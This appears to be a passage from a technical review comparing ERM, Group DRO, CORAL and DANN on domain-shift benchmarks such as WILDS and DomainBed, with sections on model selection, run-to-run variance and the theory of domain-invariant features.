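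For iWildCam, WILDS uses the simpler comparison, between familiar and new cameras, because cameras were assigned to training and testing at random and both sets were expected to be about equally hard. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones. For CivilComments, WILDS compares the average accuracy, 92.2%, with the worst group's 56.0%. Part of that gap may come from comments on which human raters disagree. This can't be checked by training on one group alone, because some groups are too small.

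WILDS leaves out datasets where the shift did little harm. In records of police stops in New York, for example, models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups and locations did not help, which suggests that the shift did not cause the gap. The shifts included in WILDS all hurt ERM, so other methods should have room to improve on it.

### ERM, CORAL and Group DRO on WILDS

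The table gives scores on the test data, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. Higher scores are better. All scores are percentages or on a scale of 0 to 100, except PovertyMap's, which is a correlation.

| Dataset | Task | ERM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species, new cameras | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.8 (0.1) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour tissue, new hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 59.5 (7.7) | 68.4 (7.3) |
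| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells, new laboratory batches | 29.9 (0.4) | 28.4 (0.3) | 23.0 (0.3) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Biological activity, new molecular structures | 27.2 (0.3) | 17.9 (0.5) | 22.4 (0.6) |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads, new countries | 51.2 (1.8) | – | 47.9 (2.0) |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 (3.6) | 65.6 (1.3) | 70.0 (2.0) |
| FMoW | Land use from satellites, later years, worst region | 32.3 (1.3) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.8 (0.8) |
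| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellites, new countries, worse of urban and rural | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) |
| Amazon | Star ratings, new reviewers, 10th percentile | 53.8 (0.8) | 52.9 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) |
| Py150 | Code completion, new repositories | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) |

Group DRO has a lower mean than ERM on nine of the ten datasets. On iWildCam, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150, the gap is more than three times the standard deviation of either method. On the other five datasets where Group DRO is lower, the gap could be partly or entirely due to chance. Camelyon17 results vary so much between runs that even ten runs per method are too few to distinguish Group DRO's 68.4% from ERM's 70.3%.

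Group DRO also did much worse than ERM on the domains it was trained on. On new iWildCam photographs from the training cameras, its macro F1 was 37.5, compared with 47.0 for ERM. On RxRx1, it was nearly eight points behind ERM on the training batches. On iWildCam's new cameras, however, its plain accuracy was 72.7%, about the same as ERM's 71.6%, so it did worse mainly on the less common species.

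One possible reason is that Group DRO drew examples equally often from every training camera, although some cameras took thousands of photographs and others only a few. But CORAL also gave each camera equal weight in training and scored slightly higher than ERM, so equal sampling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Group DRO also used the learning rate and L2 penalty that suited ERM on iWildCam, which may have hurt its performance. On the other hand, Koh and colleagues stopped training early, which favours Group DRO, and chose settings on a separate set of unfamiliar domains.

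On the WILDS dataset iWildCam, Group DRO had 243 training domains and did worse relative to ERM than on any DomainBed dataset except DomainNet. DomainBed's datasets have at most five training domains per test. The iWildCam result therefore also weakens the defence that the usual image benchmarks offer these methods too few training domains to learn from.

### The win on CivilComments

Group DRO's 14-point gain on CivilComments is the largest improvement in the table. For this test, Koh and colleagues formed four groups by combining the label with whether the comment mentions Black people. They also tried simpler ways of rebalancing the training data.

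| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| Equal sampling of toxic and non-toxic comments | 89.8 (0.4) | 69.2 (0.9) |
| Group DRO with those two groups | 90.2 (0.3) | 69.1 (1.8) |
| Equal sampling of the four groups | 89.2 (0.6) | 66.2 (1.2) |
| Group DRO with the four groups | 89.9 (0.5) | 70.0 (2.0) |

Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments gives nearly the whole gain without any record of which identities the comments mention. ERM did worst on toxic comments that mention other religions, so it was mostly failing to flag toxic comments, which were rare in the training data. Group DRO gains a further 0.8 points, which is within the variation between runs.

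With the four groups, however, Group DRO beat equal sampling by 3.8 points. Equal weights probably gave some groups too much influence, as on MultiNLI, since equal sampling did worse with four groups than with two. CORAL's apparent success on CivilComments also comes from sampling. Its worst-group accuracy of 65.6% is no better than that of equal sampling with the same groups, and its penalty was set to the lowest strength the researchers tried.

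### DANN with unlabelled data from the new domain

The first version of WILDS had no unlabelled data and no results for DANN. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples across eight of the ten datasets. For Camelyon17, these include about 600,000 patches from the test hospital, none of them used for testing. DANN was designed for this setting. For iWildCam, no unlabelled photographs from the test cameras were available, so the researchers used 819,120 from 3,215 other cameras.

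They tuned each method separately on each dataset, in more than 600 experiments, and chose settings with labelled data from validation domains. Besides DANN and CORAL, they tested *self-training*, in which a model labels the unlabelled data and then learns from its own labels. One such method, Noisy Student, fully trains a first model, then uses its labels to train a second one on distorted images. They also tested SwAV, which trains a network before any labels are used, by teaching it to put different distorted views of an unlabelled image in the same cluster.

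| Dataset | ERM | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 (1.2) | 31.9 (1.4) | 32.1 (0.7) | 29.0 (2.0) |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 (7.4) | 68.4 (9.2) | 86.7 (1.7) | 91.4 (2.0) |
| FMoW | 34.8 (1.5) | 34.6 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 36.3 (1.0) |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.33 (0.10) | 0.42 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.05) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 (0.1) | 20.4 (0.8) | 27.5 (0.1) | – |
| Amazon | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | – | – |

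Sagawa and colleagues ran DANN on six datasets, and its mean score was below ERM's on all of them. The differences on iWildCam, FMoW and Amazon could be chance, but those on Camelyon17, PovertyMap and OGB-MolPCBA are too large for that. On PovertyMap, DANN lowered the correlation as much in countries seen in training (from 0.66 to 0.50) as in new ones. On Camelyon17, it scored 3.7 points below ERM at the training hospitals and 13.6 points below at the new hospital, where alignment was supposed to help.

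A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain why DANN failed to beat ERM on data from hospitals and satellites. The same code beat ERM when the researchers trained it on DomainNet's photographs, with unlabelled sketches available, and tested it on sketches. In DomainBed, where DANN had no unlabelled data from the test domain, it had trailed ERM on DomainNet.

On Camelyon17, random changes to the training images (*data augmentation*) helped far more than DANN did. They raised ERM's score from 70.8% to 82.0%. They include changes of colour, which imitate the differences in staining between hospitals. DANN trained on the same altered images did no better than ERM trained on the originals. Augmentation added only one or two points on iWildCam and FMoW and nothing on PovertyMap. The researchers didn't use it for molecules or text, where good augmentation techniques are scarcer.

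Unlabelled data helped on Camelyon17 and FMoW, where Noisy Student and SwAV both beat ERM. SwAV also cut the standard deviation between runs on Camelyon17 from 7.4 points to 2.0. Other self-training methods did badly. FixMatch, which updates its own labels continually during training, scored 71.0% on Camelyon17, and a simpler method of the same kind scored 67.7%. Even the better methods used only part of the information in the data. When ERM was given the true labels for the extra images, its score on FMoW rose to 58.7%, compared with 37.8% for Noisy Student.

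### Patient records and X-rays

Hospitals differ in their patients and routines. A model that predicts sepsis may learn to rely on which tests doctors order when they suspect an infection, and then fail at a hospital where doctors order different ones. The studies below measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

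In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) combined four collections of intensive-care records from the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States, with 311,400 stays after exclusions. They predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, testing on each collection in turn after training on the other three. This gave twelve comparisons between ERM and each of five other methods, including Group DRO and CORAL but not DANN.

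Group DRO was significantly better than ERM in two of the twelve comparisons and never significantly worse, which none of the other four methods achieved. Its largest gain in AUROC was from 0.833 to 0.848, for predicting death in one of the American collections. But the significance threshold was a lenient 10%, so one or two of the twelve comparisons would probably cross it by chance, in either direction. For sepsis in the Swiss collection, Group DRO scored 0.012 lower than ERM, about as much as it gained in its better results. The average AUROC over all twelve was 0.787 for Group DRO and 0.786 for ERM.

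The choice of training data mattered more. AUROC could drop by 0.2 when a model trained on one collection was tested on another. ERM trained on several collections usually did about as well on a new one as the best model trained on a single collection, and nobody would know in advance which collection was best.

Results on chest X-rays are similar. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) trained models on two American collections and tested them on one from outside the United States. On a task with eight diagnoses, Group DRO had an AUROC of 0.856 and ERM 0.862. On pneumonia alone, Group DRO was ahead, by 0.725 to 0.718. When the researchers chose the settings on a third American collection, Group DRO led in both tasks, by 0.015 and 0.033. The pneumonia results varied by about 0.03 to 0.05 between repetitions, so Group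 DRO's lead in that task is uncertain. An ERM model trained on the foreign collection itself reached 0.894 on the eight diagnoses and 0.841 on pneumonia, where it was far ahead of both methods.

The same study found that Group DRO did not help where ERM's performance did not drop on the unseen domain. For predicting deaths in intensive care in the southern United States, ERM trained on other regions scored 0.879, at least as high as a model trained on southern patients, while Group DRO scored 0.856.

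Zhang and colleagues then deliberately created a severe shift. They added a copy of the correct answer to each patient's record, but made it wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the test region. ERM relied on this added answer, so its AUROC fell to 0.305, worse than guessing. A model that ignored the added answer would have scored about 0.88. Group DRO did barely better than ERM, at 0.317, even though methods for new domains are meant to resist this sort of spurious correlation.

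*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tests both Group DRO and domain-adversarial training on changes over time at a single hospital in Boston. The researchers treated three-year periods as domains, training on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2016 and testing on patients from 2017 to 2019. The tasks were to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. They tried adversarial training both without any data from the test period and with 100 to 1,500 unlabelled patients from it.

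Neither method made the models more robust overall. Some versions were significantly better than ERM and others significantly worse, but always by small amounts. Having more unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference. Tuning tended to produce settings at which the methods barely affected training, and stronger settings didn't help.

More recent data did help. An ERM model trained on patients up to 2016 beat one trained only on patients from 2008 to 2010 by as much as 0.049. Guo and colleagues also calculated that among 100 admitted patients, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the older model would miss one more case in 2017 to 2019 than in 2008 to 2010. A later paper, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, examined networks pretrained on large numbers of unlabelled health records.

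### Brain recordings, sign language and other signals

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) extended DomainBed's procedure to data that unfold over time. It tested Group DRO but not DANN. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five real datasets when settings were chosen on the training domains. The estimated error is in brackets.

| Task | New domain | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
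| Sleep stages from brain recordings | Recording machine | 62.8 (0.6) | 62.0 (0.8) |
| Sleep stages from brain recordings | Age group | 67.3 (0.8) | 65.2 (0.8) |
| Imagined movement from brain recordings | Research group's dataset | 64.3 (0.5) | 64.8 (0.3) |
| Words in Argentinian Sign Language | Signer | 53.4 (2.0) | 46.3 (2.1) |
| Physical activity from phones and watches | Device | 84.4 (0.6) | 84.2 (0.4) |

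Group DRO averages 64.5%, compared with 66.4% for ERM, and most of the difference comes from sign language. Group DRO does better only on imagined movement, by half a point.

WOODS also has two real datasets of subpopulation shift, where every group is present in training. Group DRO did not clearly beat ERM on either, even though it might be expected to do better in this setting. Its forecasting error was higher than ERM's on Australian electricity demand across months and holidays. On recognising emotions in conversations, it scored 56.1% against ERM's 57.7% when Gagnon-Audet and colleagues selected models by average accuracy. When they selected by accuracy on the worst group, it scored 58.8% against 56.3%, but ERM's score had an error of 2.8 points.

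The most recent of these benchmarks, from May 2026, covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports on 7,402 trained networks and nine methods. Neither Group DRO nor the original DANN is among them, but a method called JAT applies DANN's gradient reversal layer to the features of each kind of input and to the combined features.

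JAT did better than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains. These results are the most favourable evidence for adversarial training on new domains in these benchmarks. Depending on the inputs, JAT gained 2.6 to 4.1 points in recognising kitchen activities in a new kitchen, and 0.8 to 2.0 points in recognising actions by people, animals and cartoon characters. It gained 1.0 point in diagnosing motor faults and 0.5 points in judging the sentiment of video clips. Eight of the ten comparisons reuse the same two datasets with different inputs, so they are not fully independent. In each comparison, another method had a higher average than JAT.

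It is also unclear how much of JAT's advantage comes from removing domain information. In another test with video and sound, the models were trained on one kitchen and tested on another. With only one training domain, a domain classifier has no domains to distinguish. JAT still averaged 53.5% and ERM 51.3%, a gain of 2.2 points, compared with 3.2 points with two training kitchens. Much of JAT's benefit therefore probably comes from other parts of the method, unless it divides the data from a single kitchen in some other way.

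## How much do the results depend on tuning and chance?

Each benchmark score for ERM, Group DRO or DANN comes from a network that researchers picked from many candidates. Changing the selection rule shifts ERM's DomainBed average by more than the gap between most methods, and on some datasets chance shifts individual scores by several more points. These effects are too small to explain why Group DRO and DANN score lower than ERM on DomainNet, but they could explain many of the smaller gaps.

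### Three rules for choosing a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used three different rules to choose among their 20 hyperparameter draws for each method and test domain. They set aside a fifth of every domain's images for making these choices.

- **Training-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on the images set aside from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
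- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** tests each choice of hyperparameters on domains missing from training. If sketches are the test domain in PACS, this takes three extra networks per choice, each trained on two of the other three domains and tested on the third. The choice with the best average wins, and researchers then score a network trained with it on all three. The rule assumes that training and test domains come from one population of domains.
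- **Oracle selection** uses labelled images from the test domain. No real user has these, so the score only indicates how much a better rule could gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed the oracle to see only the final state of each network, so its scores can be too low as well as too high.

Sagawa and colleagues chose their Group DRO models by worst-group accuracy, but none of the rules uses accuracy on the worst training domain. The table gives average accuracy over DomainBed's seven datasets.

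| Selection rule | ERM | Group DRO | DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 65.0 |
| Oracle | 68.7 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 69.2 |

ERM's average varies by 5.5 points across the rules, whereas the averages of all fourteen algorithms lie within 4.4 points of each other under any one rule. A researcher who compared a new method's oracle score with ERM's score under training-domain validation would give the new method an advantage of about two points.

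Such comparisons are easy to make by accident. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists 48.6% for its own run of ERM on Terra Incognita next to 53.0% copied from DomainBed. The copied figure is an oracle score; DomainBed's ERM scored 46.1% under training-domain validation. The new run looks weak or strong depending on which of these selection rules it should be compared under.

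### Where the rule matters most

More than half of ERM's 5.5-point swing comes from Colored MNIST, and most of the rest from Terra Incognita. On Colored MNIST, the shape of the digit gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain, while colour does so 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains. When the 90% domain is the test domain, a network that learns colour from the 10% domain will score about 20% on the 80% domain, and one that learns colour from the 80% domain will score about 10% on the 10% domain. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so leave-one-domain-out validation selects it instead. This probably explains why ERM scored 50.0% on the 90% domain under that rule and 71.7% under training-domain validation.

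DANN's 0.2-point lead over ERM under leave-one-domain-out validation also comes from Colored MNIST. On the 80% domain, DANN scored 62.1% and ERM scored 50.1%, but DANN's standard error there was 7.0 points. Averaged over the five datasets not based on MNIST, DANN trails ERM by half a point with the same validation method.

On Terra Incognita, the model-selection rule changes the ranking of the methods. Group DRO scores 2.9 points below ERM under training-domain validation, 3.5 points above it under leave-one-domain-out validation and 0.6 points below it under the oracle. Much of this variation comes from one camera location, where ERM scored 49.8%, 34.4% and 59.4% under the three rules, respectively. The candidates were the same each time, so good networks were available, but the two realistic rules often did not select them.

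### Should validation data come from a new domain?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found on DomainBed that training-domain validation generally beat leave-one-domain-out validation. On WILDS, Koh and colleagues instead found that choosing models on a fixed set of validation domains, which appear in neither training nor testing, gave results on new domains as good as or better than choosing them on familiar domains. They suggest two reasons for the disagreement. WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains, while DomainBed has a few that can differ as much as cartoons and photographs. The procedures also differ; in DomainBed, for example, leaving out a domain for validation removes a large part of the training data, so the best settings for the smaller training sets may not be the best for the full one.

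Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, give a theoretical argument for validating on new domains. They assume that all domains are independent draws from one population. Let $R_{\text{new}}(f)$ be the expected loss on a new domain and $\hat R(f)$ the average training loss over $n$ domains with $m$ examples each. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change too steeply, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

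$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \le \hat R(f) + 2K_{mn} + 2K_n + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $K_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class for $N$ examples. It measures how closely the losses of some model in the class can match $N$ random plus and minus signs, so a class that can fit noise has high complexity. For linear classifiers with limited weights, $K_N$ typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. With three domains of 1,000 images each, $K_n$ is then about 32 times as large as $K_{mn}$, and collecting more images from the same three domains does not reduce $K_n$. Ordinary learning from a single distribution has no $K_n$ term. Li and colleagues conclude that the best model for a new domain should be simpler than the best model for familiar ones, and that only validation on domains left out of training will favour the simpler model.

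The bound is too loose to guarantee anything on DomainBed. With three domains and $\delta = 0.05$, its last term alone is about 2.4, while the loss can't exceed 1. That term falls below 1 only with 17 or more domains. The argument therefore depends more on the experiments.

Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a fixed, pretrained network. A single number set the strength of the L2 penalty, and they could search its whole range. The best penalty was always stronger for new domains than for familiar ones. Choosing the penalty on left-out domains gave higher accuracy in eight of eleven comparisons, by up to 6.6 points on Terra Incognita, and was never more than 0.2 points worse.

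They consider this decisive and attribute DomainBed's opposite finding to noise from tuning with too few hyperparameter draws and repetitions. DomainBed's own larger search partly supports this explanation. With 20 draws on PACS, leave-one-domain-out validation left ERM 2.5 points below its score under training-domain validation. With 100 draws the gap shrank to 0.8 points but did not reverse. The result may also not carry over to whole networks, which are much harder to tune than linear classifiers on fixed features.

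In the same paper, Li and colleagues propose that methods for new domains differ mainly in how much they simplify the model. They trained small networks with ERM and seven other methods, then measured the networks' complexity. Stopping ERM at different times produced a similar range of complexity and accuracy to switching methods, with accuracy on PACS varying by about six points. They did not test Group DRO or DANN, so the result is only suggestive for those two methods.

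### Seeds, hyperparameters and test domains

Three kinds of chance affect a comparison. The *random seed* sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The *hyperparameter draw* determines which settings a random search tries. The *choice of test domain* determines which new domain represents all the others a user might meet.

On Camelyon17, ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs that differed only in their random seed. DomainBed's error estimates also include variation from the random choice of hyperparameters and the data split, but they don't show how much each source contributes. Error estimates based only on different seeds omit the variation from the random hyperparameter search.

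More repetitions cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from the test domains. On PACS, under training-domain validation, DANN's differences from ERM were +1.7 points on art, −3.4 on cartoons, +0.1 on photographs and −5.8 on sketches. The average is −1.9, with a standard error of about 0.45 based on the repetitions, but that standard error applies only to these four domains. Predicting the difference on a fifth style requires treating the four as a sample, and the standard error from their spread is 1.7 points. DANN therefore did worse than ERM on PACS, but these results are weak evidence about whether it would do worse on another style.

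### What three repetitions can detect

The *standard deviation* measures how much single runs vary. Dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the *standard error*, which measures the uncertainty in their mean. WILDS reports standard deviations in brackets, while DomainBed reports standard errors. The same runs that give ERM's Camelyon17 result of 70.3 (6.4) in WILDS would give 70.3 (2.0) in DomainBed's notation.

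Suppose two methods each have a standard error of 0.5 points after three repetitions, as is typical on PACS and VLCS. The standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$. With so few repetitions, a t-test at the 5% level requires a gap of 2.8 times this, or about 2.0 points. If one method is truly better by one point, the test will detect it about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 13 repetitions of each method.

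Results on Camelyon17 vary much more from run to run. Given the spread that Koh and colleagues report for ERM and Group DRO, a gap between the two would need to be about 6 points with ten runs each, or about 16 with three, to be distinguishable from chance. A five-point improvement on this dataset with three runs each is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better.

Averages over many datasets are more precise than results on a single one. Under training-domain validation, Group DRO averages 1.8 points below ordinary training across DomainBed's seven datasets, and DANN averages half a point below. If the errors on the datasets are independent, these gaps are about 5 and 1.6 times their standard errors, so DANN's could be chance. On DomainNet alone, both methods do clearly worse than ordinary training under all three selection rules, Group DRO by more than seven points and DANN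 by at least two.

### Why adversarial training can be unstable

Gradient descent on a single loss goes downhill. DANN has two opponents, and each changes the problem that the other is solving. A simplified case shows what can go wrong. Let $a$ be the distance between the average features of two domains along one direction, and let $u$ be the weight that the domain classifier puts on that direction. The classifier raises $u$ while $a$ is positive, and the reversed gradient lowers $a$ in proportion to $u$:

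$$u \leftarrow u + k\,a, \qquad a \leftarrow a - k\,u$$

The domains are aligned when $a$ and $u$ are both zero. If $a$ starts at 1 and $u$ at 0, with $k = 0.1$ and both updated at once, $a$ reaches zero after about 16 steps. By then $u$ is about 1, so the next updates make $a$ negative and the domains separate again in the opposite direction. Each step multiplies $a^2 + u^2$ by 1.01, so the pair circles the solution and slowly moves away from it.

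In a real network, the spread of features within each domain and the penalties on the classifier damp this motion, and training may settle. But the result can depend on when training stops, and the domain loss is a poor guide to when to stop. If the domain classifier does no better than chance, the features may be invariant, or the classifier may not have adapted to the latest changes in them. DomainBed's search therefore includes settings that balance the training of the features and the classifier, such as one to eight classifier updates for each feature update and a penalty on classifiers whose output changes sharply with the features.

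DomainBed's results support this only in part. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, DANN's standard error was 2.3 points on Colored MNIST and 1.1 on PACS, compared with 0.1 and 0.7 for ERM. C-DANN's reached 5.5 on sketches. Under training-domain validation, however, DANN's standard error was at most 0.6 points on any dataset. MMD, which has no adversary, had the least stable result in the study, with a standard error of 9.5 points on DomainNet.

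### When familiar data predict accuracy on new data

Training-domain validation works well if the networks that do best on familiar domains also do best on new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how often this holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. For each dataset, they plotted accuracy on new data against accuracy on held-out familiar data, after transforming both with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line. The line explained 98% of the variation on FMoW, the satellite image dataset in WILDS. On iWildCam, it explained 88% for pretrained networks but only 54% for networks trained from scratch.

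On several datasets, including FMoW, changing the hyperparameters, training length or amount of data moved models along the line but not off it. Unless a method does something these changes do not, it can improve accuracy on new data only by improving accuracy on familiar data. Group DRO's result on iWildCam fits this pattern, since it scored lower than ERM on both the old cameras and the new ones.

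Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such a line. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. In the new domain, the distance between the clouds shrinks by a factor $\alpha$, their spread grows by a factor $\gamma$, and their centres also move in a random direction. For any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})$$

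with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the move hardly matters. If $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 82% on new data, and one with 95% gets about 87%. The relation can fail if the shift is aimed at features that the classifiers rely on.

Camelyon17 is an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The wide variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model. Strong data augmentation reduced but did not remove it. On such a dataset, validation at the training hospitals can't identify the models that will do well at a new one.

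### Can these benchmarks detect robustness?

A straight line with a positive slope may also mean that the benchmark is the wrong test. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a test of robustness to spurious correlations has to penalise models for using them. A test doesn't do this if models that exploit every pattern in the training data also do best on the new data. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what such datasets miss, in which a model learned to detect collapsed lungs from the chest tubes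 doctors insert after the diagnosis.

In Colored MNIST, when the 10% domain is the test domain, a model that uses only colour averages 85% accuracy on the training domains but scores 10% on the test domain, while one that uses only shape scores 75% on both. Under training-domain validation, ERM, Group DRO and DANN all scored about 10%. These scores don't show that the methods can't help, because this selection rule favours models that use colour. With oracle selection, Group DRO reached 36.8%, ERM 28.7% and DANN 24.9%. A realistic verdict on this test would need both a better training method and a selection rule that doesn't favour the use of colour.

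This criticism limits what the negative results show about spurious correlations, but it doesn't make ERM a bad choice where accuracy on the line holds. Someone who classifies satellite images from later years wants high accuracy on those images, whether or not the shift involves a spurious correlation. But it is hard to know beforehand which kind of shift to expect.

A dataset can also contain both kinds. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test data of widely used benchmarks for subsets on which higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy on new data. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. Such a search could turn up accidental patterns, but some of the subsets correspond to recognisable cases. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to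 move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. On data like these, choosing the model with the highest average accuracy means choosing one that does worse for those patients.

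## Why can domain-invariant features fail on a new domain?

Domain-adversarial training can make the features match perfectly across domains, and the classifier can make no errors on the source domain, yet every prediction in the target domain can be wrong. The method relies on the assumption that a classifier that works in one domain will also work in another once the features no longer reveal the domain, but successful training does not guarantee this.

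### Matched features, wrong labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. In the source domain, $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when $x$ is above −1/2. In the target domain, $x$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when $x$ is below 3/2. A simple rule that predicts 1 when $x$ is between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, is correct in both domains.

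Now suppose the featuriser adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input:

$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \le 0\\ x-1 & \text{if } x > 0\end{cases}$$

The features of both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But the label is 1 for source features above 1/2 and for target features below 1/2. A prediction that is right for a feature value in one domain is wrong for the same value in the other. A classifier's source and target error rates therefore always add up to 100%, and one that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong.

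This doesn't contradict the Ben-David bound. The source error and the divergence are both zero, so the failure comes entirely from the third term, $\beta$, which is the error of the best joint classifier. It rises from 0 on the original inputs to 1 on the new features. $\beta$ is constant for fixed features, but DANN changes the features as it trains, so $\beta$ can rise unnoticed.

A featuriser that maps each target input to $2-x$ also matches the features perfectly, and with it the classifier that is perfect on the source is perfect on the target too. DANN's objective gives the two featurisers the same score. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, say that this problem affects every domain-adversarial method they know of, and that guaranteeing that training finds the right alignment is an open question. Their partial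 guarantee assumes, among other things, that the features change only gradually with the input and that the classes are well separated. Real networks may often roughly meet such conditions, which would help explain why DANN worked on several of the original digit tasks.

### When the proportions of the labels differ

In the interval example, each label makes up half of each domain. If the label proportions differ between domains, matched features cause errors no matter how training aligns the domains.

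Suppose half of the source patches contain tumour, but 90% of the target patches do. Predictions depend only on the features, so if the features have the same distribution in both domains, the predictions do too. A classifier that is perfect on the source predicts tumour for half of the source patches, and therefore for half of the target patches, so it must miss tumours in at least 40% of all target patches.

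Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, with matched features and no source error, the target error is at least the difference between the two domains' shares of positive examples. The argument extends to imperfect classifiers, because the share of examples a classifier labels positive can differ from the true share by at most its error rate. In the tumour example, the source and target errors must therefore add up to at least 40 percentage points.

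Zhao and colleagues derive a different lower bound, which also covers features that match only partly. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each of two distributions is from their midpoint. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let $d_Y$ be the square root of this divergence between the two domains' label distributions, and $d_Z$ the same quantity for their feature distributions. If $d_Y \ge d_Z$, then

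$$R_S + R_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(d_Y - d_Z)^2$$

where $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the error rates in the source and target domains. The proof goes from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions and finally to the target labels. The first and last steps cover distances of at most $\sqrt{R_S}$ and $\sqrt{R_T}$. The middle step covers at most $d_Z$, because applying the same classifier to both sets of features can't move them further apart. So $d_Y \le d_Z + \sqrt{R_S} + \sqrt{R_T}$, and the bound follows by squaring.

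For label shares of 50% and 90%, the divergence is 0.147 bits and $d_Y$ is 0.383. With perfectly matched features, the three arguments give very different minimum errors:

| Argument | What it guarantees for shares of 50% and 90% |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' final bound | Source and target errors add up to at least 7.3 points |
| The inequality before squaring, with no source error | Target error of at least 14.7% |
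| Counting positive predictions | Source and target errors add up to at least 40 points |

The simplest argument is by far the strongest here. The information-theoretic bound is useful mainly because it is linked to what DANN optimises: the loss of an ideal domain classifier is 0.69 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the features (converted from bits to natural units). A model with no errors in either domain needs $d_Z \ge d_Y$, so in this example an ideal domain classifier would reach a loss of 0.59 or less. Pushing that loss above 0.59, towards 0.69, forces the model to make errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't the tightest possible. In the interval example, it guarantees only that the errors add up to at least zero, when they add up to 100%.

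They also trained DANN on four tasks with handwritten digits and house numbers, where the proportions of the ten digits differ between datasets. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly fell while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. That fits the theory, although the slow fall could have other causes, such as overfitting to the source.

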